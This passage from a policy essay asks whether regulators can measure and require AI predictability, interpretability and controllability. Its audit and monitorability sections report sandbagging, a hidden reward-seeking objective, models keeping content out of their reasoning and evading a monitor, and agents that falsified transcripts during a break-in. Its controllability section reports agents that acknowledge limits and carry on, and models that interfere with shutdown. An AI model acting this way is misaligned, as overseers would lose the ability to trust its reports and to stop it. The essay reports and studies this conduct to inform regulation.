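The laboratory has to check the answer key because errors in it make a good forecaster look bad. Rabanser and colleagues used a customer-service benchmark in which 24 of the 50 airline tasks contained errors, and the agents' calibration improved once the researchers removed them. The repeated attempts matter too. *Beyond accuracy* tested 12 models as tools for medical assessment and found that several were flawless on one run and failed outright on another.

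The limits in the third paragraph are harder to choose. On the preprint's figures for new benchmarks, only three of the 15 models would meet the limits on both calibration and discrimination: Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 41% of all the questions correctly, and Llama 3.2 3B only 38%. The most accurate model, o1, answered 84% correctly but would fail on discrimination. GPT-4o would narrowly fail on calibration.

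The 95% floor on success is meant to stop a model from passing merely because it is predictably bad. It does not address o1's failure, which may be partly due to the test having too few hard questions. The mix of tasks therefore strongly affects which models pass, and a regulator should not let the provider choose it.

### What the clause would miss

Rare failures are hard to measure. Suppose the agent sends a passenger's passport details to a stranger once in every 100,000 requests. The test's 15,000 attempts would probably miss this. Forecasting scores also barely differ between forecasters who know about rare failures and those who don't. If an agent fails once in 1,000 tasks, a forecaster who knows this gets a Brier score of 0.000999, and one who believes it never fails gets 0.001.

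The clause also counts a leaked passport and a wrong seat as one failure each. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) observes that most agent failures are benign but a few are catastrophic, so Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in safety separately. A better clause would list the worst failures and set separate requirements for them, but the regulator would then again need enormous numbers of trials.

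*Adversarial users.* The laboratory samples requests from ordinary passengers, but a fraudster searches for requests that the assessor wrongly rates as safe. Even if the assessor is right 98% of the time, a fraudster can find requests among the other 2% and use them repeatedly. Rabanser and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks from their measurements. A regulator can hire people to attack the agent before release, but the results would not give an error rate for future attacks.

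The assessor learned from the record of one version of the agent. If the provider retrains the agent or gives it a new tool after approval, that record may no longer apply. Retraining the assessor is quick (the ratings-based one took about four seconds per model on a laptop chip), but someone first has to run the new version of the agent on thousands of tasks. A provider that updates its agent every week would find this expensive and might delay useful fixes to avoid it.

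Forecasts can also become less accurate even if the agent doesn't change. The airline may move its bookings to a new database, or passengers may start making different requests. *Beyond the high score* (2025) notes that what an assessor learns depends on the mix of cases it was trained on. Approval under such a clause should therefore expire after a fixed period, even if the provider has changed nothing.

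## Can interpretability be measured well enough to require it?

A regulator could not enforce a rule that frontier models must be "interpretable", because researchers have no agreed test of how much of a network they understand. They can sometimes show that a model contains a particular mechanism, but not that it contains no dangerous ones. Regulators can still require some narrower measures that help people investigate a model, and check whether developers comply.

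### What a developer could offer

A bank that uses AI to decide on loans might offer a regulator any of these:

| What the bank offers | Example | What it could prove |
|---|---|---|
| A model simple enough to read | A scorecard that adds points for income and deducts them for missed payments | How the model reaches every decision, and which inputs it never uses |
| An explanation produced afterwards | A report that missed payments counted most against an applicant | Which inputs changed this decision, if the explanation is accurate |
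| An analysis of a network's internals | A pattern of activity that tracks applicants' ages | That the network contains certain information or a certain mechanism |
| The model's written reasoning | A note that the applicant is close to retirement, written before a refusal | That the model wrote this, and perhaps that it affected the refusal |

*Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) calls readable models like the scorecard "glass-box" models. A regulator can read the whole scorecard and see that it has no entry for age, although other inputs may stand in for age, as postal codes can for race. Some researchers want developers to stop explaining opaque models after the fact and build readable ones instead. That is reasonable for loans, but nobody knows how to build a general-purpose language model that a person could read like a scorecard.

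Explanations produced after a model gives its output can be convincing but wrong. Ramachandram and colleagues cite research in which laypeople trusted explanations that accurately represented the model, while experts trusted those that matched what they already believed. An experienced inspector's approval is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is accurate.

### Inside an internal audit

Suppose auditors suspect that the bank's customer-service chatbot lies about fees. The language model behind it converts text into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and transforms them layer by layer to choose each next word. The *weights*, numbers that the model learned in training, determine these transformations. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) points out that most interpretability methods need access to both activations and weights. Outsiders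 therefore can't use these methods on models that companies keep private.

The auditors might start with a *probe*, a simple classifier that looks for one kind of information in the activations. They collect, say, 1,000 conversations in which the chatbot states fees correctly and 1,000 in which it lies, and record the activations *h* from one layer. Then they train the probe to estimate the probability of a lie:

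*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *w* contains one learned number for each number in *h*, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability. The auditors test the probe on new conversations. They also have to check that it detects lying rather than something that accompanied lying in the examples, such as their own instruction to lie.

Even a good probe raises many false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of truthful conversations, and the chatbot lies in one conversation in 10,000. In a million conversations, the probe would flag 95 lies and 9,999 truthful conversations, so reviewers would have to read more than 100 flagged conversations for every lie they found.

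A probe also finds only what the auditors thought to look for. To find anything else, they need an inventory of the concepts that the model uses. Single neurons are a poor guide, because most of them respond to a jumble of unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that approximates each activation as a combination of a few *features* from a large dictionary:

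*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each *d* is a feature and each *a* is its strength. Training penalises the use of many features at once, so most strengths are zero. Another AI model labels the features by examining the texts that activate them. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reported in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. He thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the company had found at most about 3% of them.

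A label is a guess about what a feature does, which auditors can test by strengthening or weakening the feature. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model began to mention the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers can also trace how features activate one another. For example, when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin".

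Finally, auditors can translate activations into words. Anthropic's Jacobian lens does this by estimating how small changes in a layer's activations affect later ones, on average, across many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions add enough noise to corrupt the average. They got better results by grouping similar activations and mostly discarding the groups that translated badly. If "deceive" turns up in a translation, auditors have a lead, but they still need to test it by intervening on the model.

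### Searching for a planted flaw

Anthropic tested this kind of audit in 2025. One team secretly trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated graders used in training would reward, even if users would dislike it. Four other teams, who did not know this objective, then had three days to investigate the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and did not find it.

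This is good evidence that access matters, but weaker evidence that interpretability tools do, because the successful teams could also search the training data. Amodei wrote only that some of the teams had used the tools productively. The exercise also did not measure the rate of false alarms, because every team examined the same flawed model.

In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of a similar game that tested ten ways of detecting *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. The auditors could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the normal ones.

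A regulator could use such games to test auditors before relying on them. By the formula for clean trials, an auditor would have to find 29 planted flaws in a row to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in ten. The regulator should also include sound models to count false alarms. The test could still overstate an auditor's skill, because planted flaws may be easier to find than accidental ones.

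### Anthropic's 2027 goal and its change of priorities

In his essay, Amodei described a long-term aim of building an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He bet strongly that researchers would achieve this within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. But Amodei opposed making such scans compulsory at that stage, because it was unclear what a law should require companies to do. He preferred that companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release.

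In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from its main long-term project of fully understanding how networks work. It now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating activations into text was going better. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitors, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

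Anthropic could still meet its 2027 goal, since a tool might detect most problems without explaining the whole model. Lindsey also attributes the shift partly to recent incidents, which have given interpretability researchers urgent work. But Amodei's caution about mandates looks justified, because a law that had required complete explanations in 2025 would have tied developers to a research programme that two leading teams have since scaled back.

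### Does written reasoning show what drove an answer?

Many models write out their reasoning, or *chain of thought*, before they answer. Anyone with the text can read it without special tools, but it may leave out what led the model to its answer.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%.

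Those results count against a rule that requires *faithful* reasoning, meaning reasoning that reflects how the model reached its answer. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, published in December 2025, argues that for most practical purposes *monitorability* matters and faithfulness is unnecessary. Monitorability is how well someone can use the reasoning to identify particular things about the model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. For example, a model might omit half of its reasons and still reveal that it plans to delete a customer's files.

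Monitorability is easier to measure. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) describes hint tests from OpenAI's suite in which a separate monitor reads a model's reasoning, without the final answer, and predicts whether the hint influenced the model. Other tests check whether the reasoning reveals the steps needed to solve a problem, or whether the model is about to mislead the user. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors did better with written reasoning than with actions alone, and that frontier models were generally but not perfectly monitorable. Longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor.

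A regulator could set a minimum score on such tests, but newer models may be less able to reach it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that this source of evidence might be fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* offered some reassurance, because a model that can't control its written reasoning will have difficulty hiding anything from a monitor. But in November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* predicted that models would become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they became more intelligent. Models that are better at predicting text can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, and some kinds of further training can give them more control over what they write.

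Drawing on AISI's tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) also reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. These tests measure what models can do when instructed, and AISI has no figures on how often they do it in ordinary use.

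Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded models for reasoning that carried more information about their outputs. Monitorability improved in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, including one that had learned to evade a monitor. Their method uses no monitor during training, which matters because training a model to satisfy the regulator's monitor may teach it to write reasoning that only looks innocent.

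For now, disclosure seems a better requirement than a minimum score. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes five conditions that must hold for monitoring to work, the last being that the monitor catches the harm, and an indicator for each that developers would publish. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) wants every frontier lab to publish how improvements in text prediction relate to the difficulty of the problems its models can solve without written reasoning. Regulators could then anticipate a decline in monitorability before a model fails a test.

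### Can anyone show that a danger is absent?

Orgad and colleagues call verification a central challenge for regulation. They consider it "largely unsolved" whether interpretability can support credible claims that a model contains no dangerous mechanisms, even when its weights are public. Their position paper does not test this view, but evidence from audits supports it. Auditors have labelled only a small share of the features in large models, probes detect only what someone has trained them to detect, and Anthropic's exercise showed that teams could find a flaw but did not show that they could rule one out. The view does not hold for models as simple as the scorecard, because a regulator can read every rule.

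Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, is optimistic about using it to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little", as Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes him. How little depends on how often the audit would have found a real problem. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and an audit that never raises false alarms finds nothing. If the audit detects three hidden objectives in four, the chance falls to 2.7%:

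(0.1 × 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9) ≈ 0.027

If it detects one in ten, the chance falls only to 9.1%. Nobody knows the detection rate for objectives that arise by accident in frontier models, so a regulator can't tell which of these figures is closer. This doesn't settle whether other evidence could show that an opaque system is safe.

### What regulators could check today

Regulators could require access for outside researchers, reliable logs, and accuracy tests for explanations. Access and logging are procedural duties, and only the accuracy tests set a standard that the system or its explanations must meet for the system to be used.

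*Access.* Approved auditors should be able to examine the weights, activations, training data and full written reasoning of the version the developer plans to release. Ordinary customers often see much less. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, OpenAI gave them only summaries of its models' reasoning, and some Anthropic models omitted the reasoning by default. Auditors could work on the developer's premises to reduce the risk of theft. A regulator can check compliance by having an auditor run a standard set of tools. The regulator would still need specialists. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes a system that would let domain experts question a model's behaviour without understanding its internals, but this is so far a research agenda.

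*Logging.* In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed better forgeries. The investigators also could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers.

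A logging rule should therefore require developers to store records where agents can't alter them, and to keep the exact version of any model involved in an incident. Researchers can recompute the activations later from the weights and the original inputs, so developers don't need to store the activations. An inspector can test the log storage by instructing an agent to edit its own log and checking whether it succeeds.

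*Accuracy.* Ramachandram and colleagues note that few regulations define a sufficient explanation or how to evaluate one, and the EU AI Act's transparency article leaves much of this to later standards. One workable test is to change the system or its inputs and check whether the explanation correctly predicts the result. If the bank attributes a refusal to missed payments, removing them from the file and changing nothing else should change the decision or at least raise the score. For claims about a system's internal workings, Orgad and colleagues recommend altering the component in question and checking that the target behaviour changes as predicted while unrelated behaviour stays the same. They also want explanations to remain stable when researchers repeat the analysis with small variations.

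As with tests of forecasts, an independent laboratory should choose the cases and keep them secret. It should also compare the tool with simpler methods, because prompting and further training often steer language models better than interpretability techniques do. If a bank's explanations correctly predict 95% of changed decisions in the test, the bank has shown that they are useful for similar applicants, at least until it retrains its model.

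## Can controllability be measured well enough to require it?

A regulator can measure part of controllability fairly well by repeatedly ordering a system to stop and recording how often and how fast it does. It is harder to establish that the people in charge will notice a problem in time and act on it. Testing the developer's off switch also doesn't show whether anyone can stop copies of the model running on other people's computers.

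### From noticing a problem to reaching safety

The ISO/IEC technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) defines controllability as the property that lets a controller intervene in an AI system's functioning. The controller can be an authorised person or something else outside the system, such as a monitoring program. To be controllable, the system must show its state to the controller well enough for the controller to control it, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions.

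Both conditions concern the machine, but the controller also has work to do. For an armed drone heading towards a bus, the whole sequence looks like this:

| Step | Example | What a tester could measure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The operator sees that the target is a bus | Share of planted errors noticed, and how soon |
| Decide | The operator chooses to abort | Time taken, and share of correct decisions |
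| Command | The operator sends the abort signal | Time taken, and whether this person has the authority and the access |
| Comply | The drone breaks off its attack | Share of commands obeyed, and time taken |
| Reach a safe state | The drone lands in an empty field | Time taken, and where the drone ends up |

The last step matters because stopping can itself be dangerous. A drone that obeys a stop command by cutting its engine over a market could fall on the people below. ISO/IEC define a safe state as one that does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control, and they count uncertain states as unsafe.

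Control works only if all five steps are finished before the harm occurs. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when its driver-assistance system fails and sounds an alert, with a stationary lorry 100 metres ahead. The car's excellent brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second, so it stops in 2.5 seconds and 25 metres. To stop short of the lorry, the driver has to start braking within (100 − 25) / 20 = 3.75 seconds of the alert.

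NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, cites very different driver response times in its assessment of automated lane-centring. In one study, distracted drivers began to steer about 0.7 seconds after an audible or vibrating alert. Other studies suggest that drivers take around 10 seconds to return their attention to the road. A driver who brakes after 0.7 seconds would stop 61 metres short of the lorry, but one who needs 10 seconds would hit it at full speed after five. Brakes twice as strong would extend the deadline for braking only from 3.75 to about 4.4 seconds, so this car could pass any test of its stopping time and still crash.

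### How carmakers grade a driver's control

Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, assessors assign each hazard to one of four classes based on how likely it is that the driver or other people involved could react in time to avoid the harm. The last column applies the earlier formula for clean trials to the percentages that assessors commonly attach to these classes.

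| Class | Description | People able to avoid the harm | Trials needed without a failure (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | Controllable in general | Practically everyone | n/a |
| C1 | Simply controllable | At least 99% | 299 |
| C2 | Normally controllable | At least 90% | 29 |
| C3 | Difficult to control or uncontrollable | Under 90% | None |

Few carmakers will put 299 people through a staged emergency for every hazard, so assessors often rely on expert judgement to tell C1 from C2. Even for C2, an industry code of practice accepts 20 trials without a failure, which is only enough to support a claim that at least about 86% of drivers can control the hazard.

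Assessors combine the controllability class with the severity of the harm and how often the situation arises to determine how strictly the carmaker must engineer the electronics, from level A up to level D. For a potentially fatal failure in a common situation, C1 leads to level B and C3 to level D. A carmaker can therefore sell a car whose driver could do nothing about a fault, provided it takes much more care to prevent the fault, but a rule that made controllability a precondition would remove that option.

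Assessors also have to assume a particular kind of driver, whom *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes as average, in suitable condition and with standard training. That description overstates the readiness of someone who has spent an hour watching the car drive itself. *A fusion safety and security analysis framework for intelligent and connected vehicles* criticises the standard's approach because it tends to neglect human error. NHTSA's analysts found no clear guidance in the standard for highly automated cars, some of which have no steering wheel, and rated every hazard in highly automated cars C3.

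### Measuring a system that has no driver

In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the existing measure of controllability, for driverless vehicles, with a measure of how well the car hands control to its own backup system. Testers introduce a fault and record how long the car takes to detect it, to start the backup manoeuvre and to reach a minimal-risk condition, such as standing on the hard shoulder. They also record where the car stops. The car must complete all three steps before the fault becomes dangerous, and the results apply only to the type of fault and driving conditions tested.

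Shinde and colleagues propose grading a car by the lower end of the confidence interval around its success rate, so that a developer can't claim too much from a few trials. If a car reaches safety in 198 of 200 trials, its observed success rate is 99%, but the trials only support a claim that the true rate is at least about 97%, at 95% confidence. They also compare the grade that engineers expected from the design with the one that the tests support. These can differ because, for example, a car designed to pull over can't do so where parked vans block the hard shoulder. They don't set a universal pass mark because they think it should depend on the type of vehicle, the conditions and how much risk the people affected will tolerate.

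A regulator could adapt this for AI agents with three measures:

- *Time to halt.* The clock should run until everything the agent started has stopped, including queued emails and helper agents. A limit on the slowest 1% of halts would be more useful than a limit on the average. OpenAI has already published a halt time for its internal systems.
- *Share of commands obeyed.* Testers should count commands to pause, change course or leave a file alone, as well as commands to stop. They should also count needless halts, because an agent that stops at the slightest excuse would otherwise get a perfect score.
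- *Range of conditions.* An agent that stops when idle may not stop halfway through a payment, after ten hours of work, or after reading a web page that tells it to ignore its supervisor.

As in the drone example, showing that a halt command works 99.9% of the time takes 2,995 trials without a failure, but testers can automate these trials for software. A halt command is also easier to test than harmlessness in general, because the tester knows exactly what the system should do.

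### Agents that acknowledge a command and carry on

Li, Feng and Sun (2026), in *AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability*, tested whether AI agents obey explicit limits. Their benchmark, ControlBench, contains 900 tasks, 150 in each of six categories. These categories include gathering information about a company's internal systems, tampering with software suppliers and keeping unauthorised access to a computer. Each task combines a goal, a control condition, a behaviour the agent must not complete and a criterion for judging it. The researchers generated candidate tasks using techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards, filtered them with a language model, and had people revise and select the final set.

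OpenClaw agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 attempted the tasks, first without extra safeguards and then with each of two kinds of add-on. An agent failed if it continued towards the forbidden result despite the control condition.

| Failure rate | No add-on | SafeSkills | AutoSkills |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 63% | 58% | 59% |
| Gathering internal information | 93% | 90% | 91% |
| Keeping unauthorised access | 75% | 71% | 72% |

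SafeSkills, a set of publicly available safety instructions and tools, prevented only about 45 failures in 900 tasks. Agents often acknowledged a restriction, added a warning, and then found another way to pursue the same goal. Li and colleagues conclude that agents treat control signals as preferences expressed in conversation rather than as binding orders.

The results are a good reason not to rely on agents to obey. However, the 63% failure rate covers several kinds of failure, including giving usable advice, attempting a forbidden action and continuing after a stop signal. The main results do not separate these, so they don't show how often agents ignore stop commands. The tasks were also chosen to be difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use is probably much lower. OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5.2, and these may do better or worse. Researchers have separately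 found that, in artificial tests, some models interfere with attempts to shut them down.

ControlBench mostly tests the "comply" step inside the model, where it is weakest. A developer can also put the off switch outside the model, in software that passes on the agent's actions and can block them. The agent then can't send an email after a halt, even if the model ignores the order. Li and colleagues recommend a design along these lines, though they have not built and tested a complete version. A regulator should test the whole system with the model actively trying to continue, because an agent with broad access to a computer might find a way around the switch.

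### Overseers who trust the machine too much

External switches still need someone, or something, to use them. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms and found little support for the assumption that people can do this well. They tend to defer to automated advice even when it is wrong, and the problem persists after training. Under the EU AI Act's article on human oversight, overseers should remain aware of this tendency, known as automation bias, but awareness alone may not help much.

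Working conditions make human oversight harder. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green notes that people who review automated decisions, such as bans on Gmail accounts, have many cases and tight schedules. A reviewer with 400 cases in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each, and agreeing with the computer is the quickest way to finish.

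Green's second argument is that oversight rules can do harm by legitimising systems that agencies should reject. Suppose a welfare agency wants to use an algorithm that often wrongly flags claimants for fraud. If the law requires only that an official review each flag, the agency can comply by hiring reviewers. The algorithm then looks acceptable although it is no more accurate, and when an innocent family loses its benefits, the agency and the supplier can blame the reviewer. Green would instead require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval before adopting it.

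In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) observes that human review is becoming the default safeguard in American rules on government AI, but doubts that it preserves accountability.

### Can better design fix this?

People sometimes oversee algorithms well. Green himself cites a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a software fault produced wrong risk scores and staff overrode many of them. The staff had heard the calls, so they could check the scores against them, and they were allowed to disagree. A reviewer who sees only the algorithm's output has neither advantage.

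NHTSA's ratings suggest how much its analysts think an attentive overseer reduces risk. They considered five hazards of a system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. If the design kept the driver engaged, four of the five needed only level B engineering. Such a design might use cameras or steering-wheel sensors to check that the driver is paying attention. If the design did not keep the driver engaged, all five hazards needed the stricter level D. The fifth hazard, in which the system actively steers the car out of its lane, was level D either way.

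Designers can also let people make decisions earlier, when there is more time. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* describes research on automated driving that distinguishes strategic, tactical and operational control, roughly choosing the route, choosing the manoeuvre and moving the wheel. A drone's crew may be too slow to stop an attack in its last second, but before launch they can confine the drone to an area without civilians and set it to return after 20 minutes. Similarly, a supervisor can give an AI agent a spending limit in advance, which applies even when nobody is watching the agent.

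Regulators can test the human steps too. *Expert-based controllability assessment of control transitions from automated to manual driving* presents a method in which trained raters judge how safely drivers take back control. For the welfare agency, a tester could slip wrong fraud flags into the reviewers' normal work and count how many they overturn. The planted errors would have to be rare, since people look harder when they expect mistakes. At one per 100 cases, 29 errors would take 2,900 cases, which a government department could reasonably handle. The tester should also count the correct flags that reviewers overturn.

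Green's criticism therefore applies mainly to rules that require a person to be present. It is much weaker against a rule that bars an agency from using a system until the agency's reviewers have shown, under their normal workload, that they catch most of the system's errors.

### Copies beyond the developer's reach

All these tests assume that a command can reach the system. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware. The developer can't switch those copies off, and withdrawing the download doesn't delete them. The person running a copy can switch it off, but that person may be using it to commit fraud. They can also retrain the model or remove any stopping mechanism that came with it.

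A legal requirement for controllability has to name the controller, because a downloaded copy of an AI system may respond perfectly to instructions from the wrong person. ISO/IEC's term "out of control state" does not quite fit this case. It describes an unsafe system that can't receive or carry out feasible instructions, for example because its connection has failed.

If a law requires developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model, they can't comply once they publish the weights, so the rule amounts to a ban on downloadable models. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 avoided this by applying its shutdown duty only to copies under the developer's control. A legislature could put a separate duty on whoever runs the model, or on the companies that rent out the computers. A cloud company can cut off a customer's server within minutes of learning what the server is doing,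 but it can't stop a model small enough to run on a laptop.

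## Do these capabilities secure the outcome?

Predictability, interpretability and controllability do not secure safe outcomes on their own. People can predict, understand and control a system that does terrible harm, and some systems are safe without one of these properties. The properties are mainly useful as evidence. They can help a regulator judge beforehand whether a system will cause harm, but only as part of an argument that connects the property to the harm.

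### Dangerous with the property, safe without it

| Property | Dangerous with it | Safe without it |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | A landmine explodes under whoever steps on it | A chess program plays moves that nobody foresaw |
| Interpretability | A lender's scorecard openly deducts points for living in a poor district | Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked |
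| Controllability | A voice-cloning model does exactly what a fraudster tells it to | Nobody can stop an airbag once a crash has set it off |

A landmine is predictable only in a limited sense, because usually nobody can say who will step on it. A rule requiring foreseeable *effects* would therefore exclude most minefields. But a militia that mines the path villagers take to their well can predict quite accurately whom it will kill. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, Pakistan has linked these capabilities to lawful use. That is plausible as a minimum requirement, because a commander who can't foresee or limit a weapon's effects can't reliably keep an attack within the law. But the capabilities don't ensure lawful use, since a commander who can do both may still choose to bomb a market.

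The fraudster's model is dangerous partly because the fraudster can control it. A rule that requires controllability therefore needs a second rule about what the controller may do, and that second rule will often require safe outcomes.

The examples of safe systems need a qualification, because a system can be safe without anyone knowing it. An untested drug may be harmless, but nobody should sell it yet. To know that a system is safe, people need some kind of predictability, because they are forecasting that it will not hurt anyone. They don't always need to understand the system or be able to stop it, because they may be able to test it instead.

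### Proven accuracy or readable models

The philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors should judge AI as they judge drugs, by whether careful tests show that it works. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and researchers still aren't sure why it helps. Doctors have also harmed patients by trusting convincing explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. London considers a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models deadly. He would limit each AI system to the specific tasks where tests have shown it to be accurate, and would keep checking it in use.

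A Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening comes close to what London asks for. It tested a kind of AI that journalists and doctors often call a black box, as in Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard practice, in which two radiologists read each mammogram (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026). The AI sorted mammograms into those needing one radiologist and those needing two, and helped the radiologists detect cancers.

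| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (share of cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that screening fails to find and doctors then diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. The researchers had decided in advance that the AI would pass if it did not raise the rate of these cancers by more than 20%. They estimated that it reduced the rate by 12%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The AI therefore passed, but the trial does not establish that it reduces interval cancers. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the study "was not powered to show superiority".

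This trial is strong evidence that an opaque tool can be safe enough for a well-defined job. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so it is not evidence for letting the AI work alone. Interval cancers were also common enough to count, at roughly 82 in one group and 93 in the other, but a trial of this size could not measure a harm that affects one woman in a million.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes the trade-off between accuracy and readability that London's argument relies on. In 2019 she argued that for high-stakes decisions developers should build readable models rather than try to explain opaque ones afterwards. With well-organised data, such as medical or criminal records, she finds that readable models are often about as accurate as opaque ones. One of her examples, a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences, predicts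 rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that some US courts use.

Rich Caruana and colleagues had a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives. It rated asthmatics as *less* likely to die than other patients, which was true in the hospital records because doctors sent asthmatics straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the scores to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that was keeping asthmatics alive. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it to answer a different question.

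London is right about the network, but the case still favours Rudin on safety. The network would have passed an accuracy test on past records. A trial of sending patients home would have exposed the problem, though perhaps only after some asthmatics had died. Someone reading the model could find the problem without putting anyone at risk.

Other writers take positions in between. *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* argues that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, which gives designers a reason to care about interpretability, because a tool has no benefit if doctors won't use it. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?*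 argues that explainability matters but does not automatically outrank other considerations.

A regulator could combine London's and Rudin's positions by requiring a trial of the system in its actual use and allowing an opaque model only where it clearly beats the best interpretable one. This would probably work for reading mammograms and approving loans. It would help little with general-purpose AI, which has no single use to test and no interpretable alternative to compare it with.

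### Would a ban force developers to understand their systems?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, offers a way to get understanding and control without writing them into the rules. *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety* (Gu, 2025) reports him saying that general-purpose AI can fail in too many ways for anyone to define a safe system easily. Regulators can, however, list some things a system must never do. These *red lines* can cover what people do with AI as well as what it does by itself, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). For example, a red line might forbid an AI agent to copy itself onto another computer without permission.

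Russell would also require developers to demonstrate safety rigorously to regulators. He thinks they can't do that today because they "haven't the faintest idea how these systems actually work" (quoted in Koch, *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*). A company that wanted to sell its system would therefore have to learn to predict, understand and control it, and the regulator wouldn't have to define interpretability or choose a test for it.

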